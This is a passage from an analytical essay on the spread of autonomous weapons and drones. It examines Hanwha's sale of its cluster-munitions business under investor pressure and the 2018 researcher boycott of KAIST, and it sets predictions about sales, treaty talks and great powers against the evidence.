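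New sellers can affect the rules on weapons as well as who owns them. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* lists the arrival of makers such as China and Turkey as one reason governments never agreed on international restrictions on military drones. The sales explanation predicts a similar outcome for autonomous weapons.

However, people choose the targets for most of the drones in these datasets, so the studies can show how access to a weapon spread, but not which armies let software decide what to attack.

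### Hanwha and cluster munitions

States agreed on a treaty banning cluster munitions in 2008 but have no such treaty on drones, so cluster munitions are the better test of whether a treaty changes conduct. South Korea, Israel and Turkey have not joined the ban, yet the South Korean company Hanwha gave up its cluster munitions business in 2020, which suggests that a treaty can influence companies in countries that haven't joined it.

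Foreign investors had objected long before. The Council on Ethics, which advises Norway's sovereign wealth fund, first recommended excluding Hanwha in 2007, the year before the treaty, according to its *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021). The fund excluded the company in 2008, as did the Norwegian pension company KLP. Hanwha kept making cluster munitions for another twelve years, so these exclusions were not enough to stop it.

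The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management* links Hanwha's cluster munitions to later difficulties in the group's overseas clean-energy business. It reports that Hanwha Solutions, which makes solar equipment, tried to do business with Dutch financial firms in 2018 but halted the attempt. The Netherlands is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions and has barred its financial institutions from investing directly in makers of these weapons since 2013. The treaty may therefore have affected Hanwha through Dutch law, even though South Korea never signed it.

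In July 2020 Hanwha announced that it would spin off its dispersed munitions business into a new company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI). Hanwha expected the move to resolve uncertainty over global safety and environmental standards and to improve its brand, according to Hwang's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector*. Hwang also notes that investors were giving more weight to companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records.

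Hanwha at first planned to keep KDI as a subsidiary. Park reports in *What is ESG... Influencing Corporate Value and Investment Evaluation* that it decided on a complete sale in view of international expectations. This change of plan is the best sign that outsiders influenced Hanwha. A subsidiary would have separated the accounts, but Hanwha would still have owned a maker of cluster munitions, so investors who exclude such owners would have had no reason to invest in Hanwha again.

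Hanwha gave up little by parting with KDI. It sold 312,000 of KDI's 400,000 shares for 7.8 billion won, according to Park's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)*. That price valued all of KDI at 10 billion won, or about $9 million. An outsider might have paid a different price, because the buyer was a company set up mainly by employees who were moving to KDI, and Hanwha gave the remaining shares to the transferring staff. By comparison, Norway's fund was worth $892 billion in early 2017, according to The Local's *Norway wealth fund removes US arms giant from blacklist* (2017).

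Investors responded at different speeds. The Norwegian fund lifted its exclusion of Hanwha in September 2021, but KLP's *Decision to include companies* (2025) readmitted the company only in November 2025, citing Hanwha's statement that it planned never to return to the business.

Foreign investors and customers were probably a main cause of the sale, although most of the evidence comes from Hanwha, which had an interest in appearing responsible. The sale changed who owned the business, but KDI took over production with about 220 employees, and the South Korean army could still buy the weapons. Hanwha said it would invest more in lasers and precision-guided weapons.

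Two American companies, also outside the treaty, followed a similar course. The Norwegian fund excluded Raytheon and General Dynamics in 2005 and readmitted them after they ended their cluster-munition work. The Local reported this for Raytheon, and Norges Bank Investment Management's *Decision to revoke exclusions of companies from the Government Pension Fund Global* recorded it for General Dynamics. The fund excluded both companies before governments started negotiating the treaty, so at least some investors acted first, on their own ethical rules.

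Investors would find it harder to put the same pressure on makers of autonomous weapons. KLP gives eight examples of weapons that violate humanitarian principles, from biological weapons to cluster munitions, and autonomous weapons are not among them. They are also harder to identify than cluster munitions, which investors can recognise from their design, because a munition's targeting mode may be a software setting. The Israeli state owns IAI, so foreign funds have no shares to sell. Hanwha is much more exposed to investor pressure because it has listed shares and a solar business.

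### The boycott of KAIST

Hanwha was also involved in the clearest case of outsiders obtaining a promise about autonomous weapons. In February 2018 its subsidiary Hanwha Systems and KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre on AI and defence. Fortune (2018) cited local reports that the centre would develop software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

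On 4 April more than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, announced a boycott of KAIST. Conn (2018) reported in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* that they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

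KAIST replied within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and promised not to research weapons that lack meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, who organised the boycott, at first thought this left "some questions unanswered" (Crowder, 2018), but he called off the boycott on 9 April, the day a meeting on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva.

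The talks had some part in this. The researchers published their letter days before the meeting, mentioned the United Nations discussions in it, and demanded a kind of control that campaigners and diplomats had been debating for years. But the pressure on KAIST came from the threat of losing visits and joint projects with foreign scientists, which a university depends on more than an arms company does.

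The boycott led KAIST to make a public promise, but outsiders can confirm little else that it changed. The researchers didn't ask KAIST to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha, and they arranged no inspections. KAIST could keep its promise and still work on an armed quadcopter, as long as a person kept meaningful control, a term the promise didn't define. KAIST also said it had never planned to do otherwise. If that is true, the boycott changed only what KAIST said in public.

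The promise also didn't bind Hanwha, which has gone on to develop weapons that use AI to detect targets.

### The predictions against the evidence

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lead: designs converge before treaty language does | By 2017 several Israeli and South Korean weapons offered both an operator mode and an automatic one | The Harpy has no operator mode, while STM says a person always carries out the Kargu's strike | Weak support |
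| Sales lead: buyers' requirements converge first | Customers reportedly asked for a firing lock on the Super aEgis II by 2015 | This is the only well-documented request, and the account comes from the maker | Hardly testable |
| Sales lead: the treaty text leaves room for weapons already sold | The 2026 elements prohibit none of the known exports, and the chair removed the ban on transfers | Paragraph 25 covers the Harpy, and Israel failed to get looser wording; the transfer ban would probably have stopped no known sale | Partly borne out |
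| Talks lead: makers change designs, wording or customers | KAIST made its promise days before a Geneva meeting; STM stressed the operator's role in 2021 | STM was answering a UN report on Libya, not the talks; no maker is known to have removed a mode or refused a customer because of them | Mostly fails |
| Great powers lead: smaller states follow them | The most common definition is American; Israel and the United States both voted against the 2025 resolution | American restraint did not stop armed drones spreading, and the United States copied Iran's Shahed | Mixed |
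| Parts and war lead: armies under fire automate, whoever supplies them | Ukraine made the drones that attacked near Bakhmut in 2024; interest in loitering munitions rose after the 2020 war | Israel sold Harpys for decades before that war; sentry guns went to Qatar, which was not fighting at home | Best supported for recent cases |

Sales have done more than the talks to determine which armies own these weapons, but this doesn't show that they have done more to shape conduct. The most important case on who selects the targets is the attack near Bakhmut, which had no obvious link to an Israeli, South Korean or Turkish sale. A Ukrainian company built the drones to help Ukraine fight an invasion. Ukraine's experience with earlier exports such as the TB2 is weak evidence for the sales explanation, because armies learned to operate that drone with a human crew.

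The great powers' influence is easiest to see in voluntary commitments. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, notes that the United States signed the Seoul summit's text on military AI in 2024 but not its successor in Spain. Some of the other governments that dropped out may have followed the American example, although South Korea signed both times. Cases in which an army changed how it used an autonomous weapon because a great power had done so are harder to find.

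### Why timing can't prove the cause

A company can change its products because it expects a rule. DoDAAM's customers, for example, may have asked for their firing lock partly because they expected restrictions. An early change therefore doesn't prove that the talks were irrelevant.

A change that follows years of talks isn't proof that the talks mattered. STM's 2021 statement that the operator fully performs the Kargu's strike came after such talks, but also after the Libya report and, apparently, the drone's first export contract.

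A government's weapons purchases and its diplomatic position may also have the same cause. Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, finds that middle-sized states near conflicts tend to be less critical of autonomous weapons because they are interested in acquiring them. A dangerous neighbour could lead a government both to buy such weapons and to oppose a treaty, without the purchase causing the opposition. Pakistan doesn't fit either explanation well, because it supports legal limits while funding military AI. Hoppenbrouwers expects it to try to match India if no treaty is agreed.

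A better test compares two cases that differ only in the suspected cause. The closest available pair is Hanwha and Poongsan, another South Korean maker of cluster munitions. Both have the same government, which has not joined the treaty banning these weapons. The Council on Ethics for Norway's government pension fund recommended excluding Poongsan from the fund in 2006 and Hanwha a year later. Hanwha left the business, while the Council's *Cluster munitions*, a list of its recommendations, shows no reversal for Poongsan.

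The treaty and the Norwegian exclusion applied to both companies, so neither can explain the difference alone. The most likely reason is that Hanwha's solar business needed foreign customers and finance. Poongsan mainly makes ammunition and copper products and had less to gain by leaving. The comparison suggests that a treaty can change the conduct of a company in a country that has not joined it, if the company wants customers or finance from countries that have. However, two companies are a very small sample, and they also differ in size and management.

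Among autonomous weapons, the closest comparison is between the Harpy and the Kargu. Both makers were selling during the same Geneva talks, but only STM, which makes the Kargu, changed its wording to stress the operator's role. The talks alone can't explain that difference, but it can be explained by reports of the Kargu's use in Libya, or by the fact that the Harpy attacks radars while the Kargu can attack soldiers.

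This pair shows what companies say about their weapons, which may differ from what armies do with them. The best way to study conduct would be to compare two armies that own the same munition with the same two modes, one from a country that supports binding rules and one from a country that opposes them. If both used the automatic mode the same way, the weapon or the war would matter more than the diplomacy. Armies keep those settings secret, so outsiders cannot yet make this comparison.
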